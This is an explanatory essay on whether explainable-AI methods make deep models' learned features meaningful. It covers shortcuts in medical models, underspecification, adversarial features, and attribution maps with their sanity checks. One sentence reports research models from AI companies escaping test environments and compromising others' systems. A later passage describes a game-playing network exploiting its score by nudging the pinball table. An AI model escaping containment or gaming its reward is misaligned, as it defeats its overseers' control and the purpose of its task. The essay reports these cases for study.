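# Whether explainable AI can make the features learned by deep models meaningful to human operators

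## What a learned feature is and what would make it meaningful

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to give people an understandable account of why a model produces its outputs. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme under that name. Demand for such accounts comes mainly from fields where a wrong output does real damage, such as medicine, criminal justice and finance. Most of the difficulty lies with deep models, which are neural networks with many layers. Their behaviour depends on millions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Engineers choose the examples and the overall shape of the network, but not the intermediate quantities it computes between input and output. The question is whether people can understand these quantities well enough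 to judge whether the model learned what its designers wanted.

### Layers, activations and features

A neural network computes in stages called layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds up the results. In a very common design, it then replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the last layer gives the output.

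Two neurons are enough to show most of what matters. Suppose a hospital wants a risk score for patients with pneumonia, and gives the network two facts about each patient as a 1 or a 0: whether the patient has asthma, and whether the patient is over 65. Suppose also that training ends with these weights:

- first neuron = 2 × asthma + 1 × over 65
- second neuron = 1 × asthma + 2 × over 65
- risk score = second neuron − first neuron

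| Patient | First neuron | Second neuron | 2 × first − second | 2 × second − first | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asthma only | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Over 65 only | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | +1 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Neither neuron means much alone, since each is active both for people with asthma and for people over 65. The fourth column, twice the first activation minus the second, is 3 for every patient with asthma and 0 for everyone else, whatever their age. A weighted combination like this is a direction. If we plot each patient as a point, with the two activations as coordinates, the combination measures how far the point lies along a particular arrow.

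A feature is a property of the input that a model computes internally and represents with a neuron or a direction in its activations. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses the word in much this way, with examples from the image classifier InceptionV1. The classifier's early layers contain detectors for edges and curves, and its later layers contain detectors for wheels and floppy ears. A photograph reaches the network as a grid of brightness values, none of which represents a wheel by itself, so the model has to compute that property over several layers.

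A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is polysemantic, as are both neurons in the toy network. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images they generated to excite it strongly showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property common to all three. Such neurons make a computation hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which nobody can consider separately. The suspected cause is that networks spread each feature over many neurons, presumably to fit in more features than there are neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this by rewriting activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list.

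### Why low error does not bring human concepts

Training adjusts the weights to bring down one number, the average error over the training examples:

average error = (1/*n*) × [error(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + error(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

Here *x* is the input for one example, *y* is the recorded outcome and *f*(*x*) is the network's output. The activations in the middle layers affect this number only through *f*(*x*).

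Now take a second network in which the first neuron represents "asthma" and the second represents "over 65", with the same rule for the score. Anyone could read it. It gives each of the four kinds of patient the same score as the muddled network does, so the two networks have the same error on any set of records, and minimising error alone does not favour the readable one.

A concept is a category, such as asthma or a wheel, that people already use and can apply to new cases with reasonable agreement. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) contrasts the features of deep networks with the explicitly defined attributes that older machine learning mostly used. Older systems started with concepts, but the features a deep model learns may or may not correspond to any.

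Learned features often make sense to people, but this isn't guaranteed, so somebody has to check. Olah and colleagues report curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. They also found neurons that nobody had predicted, which respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse detail on the other. These neurons puzzled them at first, but turned out to help find the boundary of an object against a blurred background, which is a sensible thing to compute even though there was no everyday word for it.

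### The intended regularity

A low error also doesn't show that the model learned the intended regularity, which is the relation between input and output that the designers want it to learn and rely on. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues, on which the toy network above is loosely modelled. A model that predicted the probability of death from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model for triage, these patients would get less aggressive treatment, and the prediction would stop being true.

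The designers of a triage model presumably want it to predict something like the risk of death if a patient gets only ordinary care. From the records, the model learned to predict the risk of death given the care that hospitals chose to provide. The link it learned between asthma and survival is a shortcut, meaning a relation that predicts well on the training data but fails when conditions change. The usual test would not catch it, because developers typically split one set of records at random into training and test sets, and asthma predicts survival in both. Somebody must notice that the model uses asthma and know enough medicine to object.

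### Operators, developers and auditors

How much a person needs to understand depends on their role and the decision they have to make. An operator acts on the model's output. In the pneumonia case, the operator is the triage nurse, who must decide how urgently one patient needs treatment. A developer builds the model and must decide whether to release it, retrain it or repair the data. An auditor checks the model from outside and must decide whether the evidence supports its use.

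They have very different amounts of time. Olah and colleagues drew on thousands of hours of studying individual neurons and, by their own account, still understood only a small part of a single vision model. A developer can sometimes spend a fraction of that time, while the nurse has only the minutes her queue allows. *Update Opacity* (2026), a paper on systems that change after people have begun to use them, lists constraints of time, role, institutional authority and workflow. It adds that after an update the same input can give a different output, for reasons the user cannot reconstruct. What the nurse learned about the old version may no longer hold.

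Auditors usually have more time than a nurse, but they may see less than a developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta recently disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside those companies could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

A developer may not know what a learned feature means until somebody investigates it, so disclosing what the developer knows may not be enough to help the operator. Disclosure would remove what *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls "shallow opacity", meaning opacity to users only. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes two harder situations. In one, a competent person could follow any given step of the system, but there are too many connections for anyone to get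 through them all. In the other, nobody is in a position to understand the system, including its developers, for instance because people cannot fully identify what its layers mean.

### Four requirements

"Meaningful" needs a definition before anyone can test for it. Lipton's complaint in 2016 was that researchers claimed interpretability for their models without saying what they meant, and he showed that the word covered several different things. Some used it for transparency, which could mean that a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, or that each part has an intuitive explanation, or that the training algorithm has known properties. Others used it for post-hoc explanations, which tell people something useful about a finished model without necessarily showing how it works. He asked anyone making such a claim to fix a definition and then produce evidence for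 it. For a learned feature in the hands of an operator, the definition can consist of four requirements:

1. The label, meaning the words that somebody gives to the feature, describes correctly what the feature responds to.
2. The model relies on the feature to produce its output.
3. A person who has the label can apply it to new cases.
4. The person decides better for having it.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails, and the pneumonia network with its "asthma" feature is enough to show it.

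A feature's label can be correct even when the model ignores the feature. Suppose both neurons stay the same and only the last step changes, so that the risk score is now twice the second activation minus the first. The label "asthma" is as accurate as before, because the fourth column of the table has not changed. But the score is now 3 for anyone over 65 and 0 for anyone else, whether or not they have asthma. Ablation, which removes a feature from the computation to see how the output changes, shows this. Asthma contributes 2 to the first neuron and 1 to the second. For a patient who has asthma and is over 65, removing those amounts changes the activations from 3 and 3 to 1 and 2, but the altered score stays at 3. In the original network, the same ablation moves the score from 0 to 1. A nurse who saw the "asthma" feature active beside the altered score would be correctly informed about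 the activations but would wrongly conclude that asthma had affected the score.

In the original network, the label is correct and the model does rely on the feature. But its asthma input comes from old hospital records, while the nurse has only the arriving patient to go on. In an older smoker with a wheeze, asthma is hard to tell from other chronic lung disease. Two nurses given the same label could easily sort the same twenty patients differently, and neither might match the records. So nurses can know the correct label and still be unable to tell when the feature will be active. This should be even harder for features without an everyday name.

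Finally, whether an explanation improves decisions depends on the reader as well as on the explanation. Suppose every nurse can recognise asthma reliably, and the screen shows "lower risk because of asthma", which accurately describes the model. A nurse who takes it for a medical finding will move the patient down the queue, which is the harm in Lipton's example. She would have done better with no explanation, since she learned in training that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A developer who saw the same sentence and had time to investigate might ask why asthma lowers the predicted risk, and find the fault in the data.

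An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, whether or not it seems plausible. The first two requirements concern faithfulness, while the last two concern people, and meeting the last two is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. An inaccurate explanation might help simply by making a nurse slow down and look again, or it might just be persuasive. Lipton describes a system in which one model played a game and a second model, trained to match explanations that human players had given, produced the commentary. The commentary could sound reasonable and still misdescribe the first model's decisions.

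### Hope and doubt

Some researchers expect most features to turn out to be understandable if people look hard enough. Olah and colleagues believe this is typically true of neurons or, failing that, of other directions, and they support it for curve detectors with seven kinds of evidence. For example, when they rotated images, one detector stopped responding as the next became active, and when they set the weights of a replacement by hand, it behaved much the same way. They concede that they could have missed a rare second trigger. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* makes the case for the field as a whole, citing interpretable features and circuits in both language and image models, though Goodfire is an interpretability company. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argued in April 2025 that better interpretability could greatly improve people's ability to set bounds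 on a model's possible errors, and so allow uses such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires an explanation. The curve detector work is strong evidence for a correct label and for reliance, but it took specialists a great deal of time and doesn't show what a nurse could do with the result.

Sceptics think there may be no way to describe what a model learns in human terms. Lipton was wary even of simple models with named inputs, because the weight that connects vaccination with flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency. Nguyen makes a stronger claim about deep networks, that their computations may have no succinct description a person could follow. Several plausible explanations, many of them devised after the fact, can also fit the same behaviour. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, regards the quest to understand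 AI in human terms as short-sighted and a product of anthropocentric bias. His view is easier to accept for a scientific prediction that an experiment can check than for triage, where an error may be discovered through a patient's death. Nguyen's objection is more serious here, but it is a possibility rather than a finding, and it concerns whole computations, so a single feature may still have a short description.

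Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wrote in *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024) that the capabilities of neural networks were emerging faster than the understanding of their principles. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, he and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned in June 2026 that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems in cycles that can outpace human understanding. People can still see the results, they argue, but the mechanisms behind them become harder to explain. They also fear that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". They say that systems that contribute to their own development should also produce explanations that people can examine, though nobody needs to understand every parameter. They think partial understanding is worth having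 if it lets people catch a risk before it becomes too deeply embedded to undo.

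## Stating the intended regularity and its rivals

Before anyone examines a model's features, someone has to write down what the model should have learned. An explanation shows at best what the model uses, which is hard to judge without something to compare it to. The statement should give the intended regularity, the shortcuts that could replace it, and some cases where their predictions differ.

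### An invented example

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 of them from patients with pneumonia. One scanner, which staff mostly use for the sickest patients, prints a small marker in the corner of the image. The marker appears on 450 of the sick patients' images and 50 of the healthy ones. A lung opacity, a pale patch where diseased tissue lets fewer X-rays through, is also visible on 450 of the sick patients' images and 50 of the healthy ones. The designers want the model to identify pneumonia by the opacity, but it could instead learn a rival rule that uses the marker. Each rule classifies 450 sick and 450 healthy patients correctly, so both are 90% accurate.

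These counts don't settle how often the marker and the opacity fall on the same image. If they are unrelated within each group, the 1,000 images divide like this:

| X-ray | Sick | Healthy | Opacity rule | Marker rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity and marker | 405 | 5 | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| Opacity only | 45 | 45 | pneumonia | healthy |
| Marker only | 45 | 45 | healthy | pneumonia |
| Neither | 5 | 405 | healthy | healthy |

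The opacity rule and the marker rule agree on 820 images. Each is right on half of the other 180, so even there the model's accuracy can't show which rule it follows, but its individual answers can. If the model diagnoses pneumonia in images with an opacity and no marker, but not in images with a marker and no opacity, it is following the opacity rule. If the marker and the opacity always appeared together, the developer would have to create images with only one of them.

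Suppose a second hospital also has 500 sick and 500 healthy patients, but its staff assign scanners without regard to illness, and the marker appears on half of each group. The marker rule is right about 250 sick and 250 healthy patients, or 50%. The opacity rule still scores 90%. A model that weighs both signs equally, and guesses when they conflict, would score 90% at the first hospital and 70% at the second.

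Training could easily produce such a mixture. The usual training error depends on the model's confidence as well as on whether its answers are right. At the first hospital, 90% of patients with an opacity have pneumonia, as do 99% of patients with both an opacity and a marker. A model that also uses the marker can be more confident and so reach a lower error, even though it classifies no more images correctly.

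### Many models with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use "contract" for an explicit statement of how a model should behave, and "stress test" for an evaluation that could show the statement to be false. For the X-ray model, a developer could compare accuracy on images with and without the marker, test the model at the second hospital, or paste a marker onto an image and see whether the answer changes. Pasting isolates the marker's effect best, because scores at a new hospital can fall for many reasons besides the marker.

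Stress tests matter because most training pipelines are underspecified: the same data and procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out examples. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.45 with a *D* of 4. Both pairs fit the early case counts, but the first implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 12%. Which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on where it starts.

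To see whether deep models behave the same way, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the clean photographs predicted little about its score on the corrupted ones. Some corruptions produced less spread, and for a change in brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

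The same thing happened with shortcuts that the team had named in advance. They took five training runs of the language model BERT and trained each further in 20 separate runs, producing 100 models that judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 matched human similarity scores about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then compared how similar each model rated "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with how similar it rated "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. Some models relied on the stereotype much more than others, and the more accurate ones relied on it only slightly more, if at all.

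A model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records is closer to the pneumonia example. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of it, varying the random seed and the type of network unit. The intended regularity is the patient's physiology, and its rival is hospital routine, since staff usually measure creatinine in the morning but order extra tests for patients who worry them. When the team shifted the records to another time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and differed more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their seed each changed many decisions in response, but mostly about different patients or at different times.

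These experiments varied little besides the seed, so they probably understate the problem. They also imply that a stress test describes only the trained model it was run on, so a version retrained by the same recipe needs its own test.

A model can learn a shortcut even without underspecification. Doctors in one skin cancer dataset had drawn ink marks around lesions that they judged cancerous, and a classifier came to rely on the ink. Since the doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, the most accurate model for those data has to use the ink. If two rules predict equally well, the developer can exclude one without losing accuracy. In a preliminary test, the kidney model did equally well on ordinary held-out data without any time stamps. If the shortcut carries extra information, as the ink did, removing it will lower the score on the old data, which somebody has to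 accept.

### Rivals that nobody listed

A developer can list only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language, was relying on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) retells the story and uses "Clever Hans" behaviour as another name for a model's use of a shortcut.

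Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, looked for such behaviour using attribution maps, which score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. They compared a deep network with an older classifier based on Fisher vectors on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. Both were very accurate on horses. The maps highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but the lower left corner for the older classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there naming their source, and nobody had noticed it in years of use. Removing the tag sharply lowered the older classifier's score for "horse" but barely changed the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

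Only a fifth of the photographs had the tag, so the tag alone cannot explain the classifier's high accuracy on all of them. The team grouped similar maps and found that the classifier recognised horses in four ways: by the animal and rider, by the tag in upright pictures, by the tag in wide pictures, and by hurdles and other riding equipment. A few maps that point at horses would therefore not have shown that the classifier always relied on the horse.

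Grouping also revealed that the deep network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the padding that software adds to make a picture square, because for aeroplanes the padding usually continued a plain blue sky. The team had already inspected maps for all 20 categories by eye and missed this. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. Attribution maps suggested both shortcuts, but the image edits are better evidence because they show directly that the output depends on the tag or the padding.

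Medical datasets can make shortcuts almost unavoidable. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained models on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive images were 408 X-rays collected from publications and websites, and their negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays at a single American hospital. The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. The gap also appeared in simpler models, and it persisted when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

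Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that mark left and right. The style of these letters differed between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between one positive and one negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive image and rose about a millionfold for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had far smaller effects. One pair of images cannot give an average effect, but these changes are hard to reconcile with a model that bases its predictions on the lungs.

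DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a model at another hospital is not enough, because some shortcuts work there too. Their networks could detect a patient's sex at new hospitals, and models can even predict race from X-rays. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model could use sex to help predict the disease without using any sign of it. A new hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut's link with the disease differs there. In the invented example, the second hospital was useful because the marker was independent of disease there.

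More data will not necessarily help either, as *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out. Another 10,000 images from the same two sources would repeat the same coincidence. It may be better to check the data before training on them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does this with classifiers that each respond to one possible shortcut. If such a classifier can tell positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, an early public collection built by computer scientists, contained shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, while three datasets curated by medical professionals did not. This result is encouraging for the curated datasets, but it covers only the shortcuts that the classifiers tested for.

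It is unclear how much harm the COVID-19 models did. According to Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts*, at least one of them reached several hospitals, though DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". All the models that D'Amour, Lapuschkin, DeGrave and their colleagues examined date from 2020 or earlier, so their numbers are not estimates of how often a model built in 2025 or 2026 takes a shortcut. Low error alone still does not rule out a shortcut.

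### Features that people cannot see

Anyone could recognise the shortcuts described so far once they were pointed out. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a model's answer, suggest that this isn't always so. In a well-known case, a change invisible to people made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers thought such errors were a defect, perhaps caused by fitting random noise in the training data.

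Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue instead that the alterations exploit patterns that really do predict the right answer. They use "feature" more broadly than usual, for any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number. With the label *y* set to +1 or −1, and *f* scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, they define two properties:

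- *f* is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero.
- *f* is robustly useful if the average is still above zero after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to every input.

For the X-ray marker, let *f* be +1 with a marker and −1 without, and let *y* be +1 for pneumonia and −1 otherwise. At the first hospital, the product of *f* and *y* is +1 for 900 images and −1 for 100, which averages 0.8. The opacity also averages 0.8, so the two are equally useful by this measure. But an adversary who can add or erase markers can make the product −1 for every image, so the marker is useful but non-robust under these definitions. Ilyas and colleagues claim that ordinary photographs contain many useful, non-robust features that are too faint or too scattered for people to notice.

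Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. For each training picture, they chose a category at random, altered the picture imperceptibly until an existing model assigned it to that category, and relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", so the set looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on normal ones with correct labels. Its accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for normal training and about 10% for guessing.

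A second version of the experiment addresses the possibility that a little of the visible content had leaked into the new labels. It relabels every category as another by a fixed rule, so that all the dogs, for example, are labelled "cats". A model that learned from what people can see would get nearly every test picture wrong. The new model still scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something else that holds for normal pictures.

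Ilyas and colleagues argue from this result that no explanation can be both faithful to a model and meaningful to people as long as the model relies on such features. A method that forces explanations to look natural will hide part of what the model uses. They think developers have to build human preferences into training, and they showed that this can help. A model trained on pictures they had rebuilt to keep mainly the robust features was much harder to fool.

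The experiment shows that invisible features alone can support a good deal of accuracy. It does not show how much of an ordinary model's accuracy comes from them, and the team accepts that some adversarial examples have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes one possible cause, superposition, which is the packing of more features into a network than it has neurons. "Invisible" may also be too strong. The philosopher Cameron Buckner cites experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people guessed how a machine had labelled adversarial images, including some that looked like nonsense, and did better than chance on most of the images.

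### Artefact or real pattern

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts the finding but adds a third option to noise and real signal. This is the artefact, which predicts something but arises partly from how a system processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph is good evidence of where the light was, though there was no flare in the scene. Buckner used to get a visual migraine, with a jagged shape spreading across his sight, when he cycled through a particular German forest in flickering sunlight. For a time the shape perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, but it was not a feature of the forest.

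Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Those contrasts are real and may matter a great deal to other birds. So a feature isn't necessarily an artefact just because people can't see it. The inscrutable features that help deep networks predict how proteins fold could be real patterns or artefacts.

Buckner connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far supports "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green" equally well. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because they have always used that word for such predictions. W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped people to notice similarities worth relying on. A deep network has no such history, and Buckner asks whether it might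 start from different similarities that work as well or better.

He suggests three ways to tell an artefact from a real pattern. The first is to find out how the feature arises, as researchers did when they traced checkerboard patterns in generated images to a particular step in the computation. The second is to see whether very different methods find the same feature. The third is to intervene. For example, treating the migraine would change nothing in the forest.

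Agreement between methods would not have shown that the hospital's marker was spurious, because any method could find it in the image. DeGrave's simpler models likewise failed in the same way as the complex one. Intervention works better here if it starts from the disease, because pneumonia causes the opacity, not the other way round. If doctors cure the patient, the opacity fades, but the same scanner still prints the marker.

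Even then, whether a feature is an artefact can depend on what someone wants from it. Buckner's example is the film director J. J. Abrams, who filled *Star Trek* with lens flares on purpose. A "wrong" feature can also be useful for another purpose. The marker is a bad guide to pneumonia but a good guide to which patients the staff were worried about, and a hospital might want to predict that to plan staffing. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a network that scored endlessly at a pinball video game by nudging the table and never using the flippers. It did what the score rewarded, and this counts as cheating only if the designers meant it to play as people do on a real table. The kidney model is less clear-cut, because kidney function varies over the day and the time of a test does not depend only on hospital routine.

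A feature is therefore wrong only relative to a stated purpose and to the changes under which the relation should still hold, such as a new scanner or a different hospital. Whether people recognise the feature is a separate matter, since the marker is easy to recognise but still a shortcut, and a pattern that nobody can see might hold at every hospital. But the developer can choose test cases for the marker because anyone can see which images have one. To do the same for a feature that nobody can recognise, the developer must first find it in the model and measure where it is active. Until then, the developer can only run broad tests, such as trying new hospitals or retrained copies, which can show that something is wrong but not what.

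## Locating the input regions that drive a prediction

A developer who doesn't yet know which features a model uses can start by asking which parts of the input the output depends on. Attribution maps can score each pixel of an X-ray or each entry in a patient's record. For images, the scores usually appear as a coloured overlay.

The many methods for computing the scores often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order of importance, and 0 would mean no relation. The methods disagree partly because they measure different things, as a model with only two inputs can show.

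### Four ways to compute a score

The gradient of the output *f* with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Multiplying it by the input's own value gives a simple score:

gradient × input: score of *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

The model *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ × *x*₂ outputs 6 at the point (2, 3). The gradient is 3 for *x*₁ and 2 for *x*₂, so multiplying each input by its gradient gives scores of 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6. These scores measure sensitivity, since raising either input by 1% raises the output by 0.06, which is 1% of that input's score. They add up to 12, so they can't be shares of the output.

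Computing the gradient for every pixel takes only one backward pass through the network, so this method suits a developer who wants a quick look at how the output responds to small changes. But if a model is already almost certain that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, slightly fading the opacity may barely change the output. The opacity will then score near zero even though it is the reason for the prediction.

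Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with this by looking further away. The method starts from a baseline *b*, an input that is meant to contain no information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from there to the actual input and averages the gradient along the way:

integrated gradients: score of *x*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + *α*(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

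From the baseline (0, 0), the gradient for *x*₁ rises steadily from 0 to 3 and the gradient for *x*₂ from 0 to 2. Their averages are 1.5 and 1, so the scores are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 3 × 1 = 3. From the baseline (0, 3), only *x*₁ changes. Its gradient is constant at 3, so it scores 2 × 3 = 6, while *x*₂ scores 0.

Both pairs add up to 6, the difference between the output at (2, 3) and the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness, and it makes the method well suited to dividing up a total when there is a sensible baseline. The 0 for *x*₂ means only that *x*₂ has the same value as in the baseline. The model still uses *x*₂, since setting it to 0 would take the output from 6 to 0. Similarly, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, however much the model relies on it.

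The straight-line path is also a choice, and a path from (0, 0) that raises *x*₁ first and then *x*₂ would give scores of 0 and 6. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that any path keeps completeness and most of the method's other formal properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report counterexamples to the original claim that those properties single out the straight line, and prove that some other sets of properties do. These results do not determine which baseline a hospital should use.

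Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it. The method switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each input makes. With *n* inputs, and *v*(*S*) for the output when only the inputs in the set *S* have their actual values, the formula is:

Shapley value of *x*ᵢ = Σ over sets *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

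In the example, starting from (0, 0), the first input added contributes nothing and the second contributes 6, so each has a Shapley value of 3. Integrated gradients gave the same answer, but the two methods can differ. For *x*₁ × *x*₂² at the same point, the output is 18. Integrated gradients assigns 6 to *x*₁ and 12 to *x*₂ because the output rises more steeply with *x*₂. The Shapley values are both 9 because the output is 0 when either input is 0.

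Shapley values need only the model's outputs, so an auditor without access to the weights can compute them. They suit records with a modest number of entries, since ten entries have only 1,024 combinations. An X-ray has too many pixels to try every combination, so SHAP, the popular software for computing Shapley values, hides blocks of pixels instead. SHAP usually takes its baseline from the training examples.

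Grad-CAM is for images, and developers choose it when they want a rough map of the region behind one particular answer. It was designed for convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors all over an image. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of activations showing how strongly it responded at each location. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps *A*ₖ from a late layer, averages the gradient of the output over the *Z* locations in each to get a weight, and adds the maps together:

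weight of map *k*: *w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) × Σ over locations of ∂*f*/∂*A*ₖ(location)

Grad-CAM score of a location = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ × *A*ₖ(location))

Suppose two detectors respond to the corner of an X-ray where the scanner prints its marker. The detector for letter shapes has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and the detector for bright spots has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2. The corner's score is (4 × 0.5) + (1 × 2) = 4. The map cannot show evidence against the answer, because the formula replaces negative totals with zero. The map is also coarse, often only 7 by 7 squares stretched over the whole image.

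| Method | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ | Question about *x*₁ × *x*₂ at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 6 | 6 | How strongly does the output respond to a small proportional change in this input? |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | How much does this input add as both rise together from zero? |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 3) | 6 | 0 | How much does this input add as *x*₁ rises from 0 and *x*₂ stays at 3? |
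| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | How much does switching this input on add, averaged over both orders? |

### Maps that survive the loss of the model

A map that outlines a bird can mislead people about why a model answered "bird", even though it looks like a good explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an ordinary edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all, produced pictures strikingly similar to those of some attribution methods.

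The main test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a model's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the saliency maps at each stage. If a map describes what the model has learned, it should change a great deal. Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM did. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, gave nearly the same maps after the learned weights had been replaced. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's.

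With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of the bird stayed visible through several stages, largely because both methods multiply by the pixel values. But the signs of the scores were soon scrambled, and the correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers lost their learned weights. A map without signs would not have shown this change.

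Adebayo and colleagues also trained models on shuffled labels. These models memorised the labels of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

Later work narrowed these conclusions without overturning them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the result depends on the task. When it used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed the check. This makes sense because when an image contains only one object, maps from a trained model and a randomized one may both highlight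 that object.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking explanation methods by how much their maps change when a model's layers are randomised. A method that produced pure noise would score very well, because two patterns of noise have nothing in common. A faithful map also shouldn't change completely, because randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so the map's values for the lake should be near zero both before and after randomisation.

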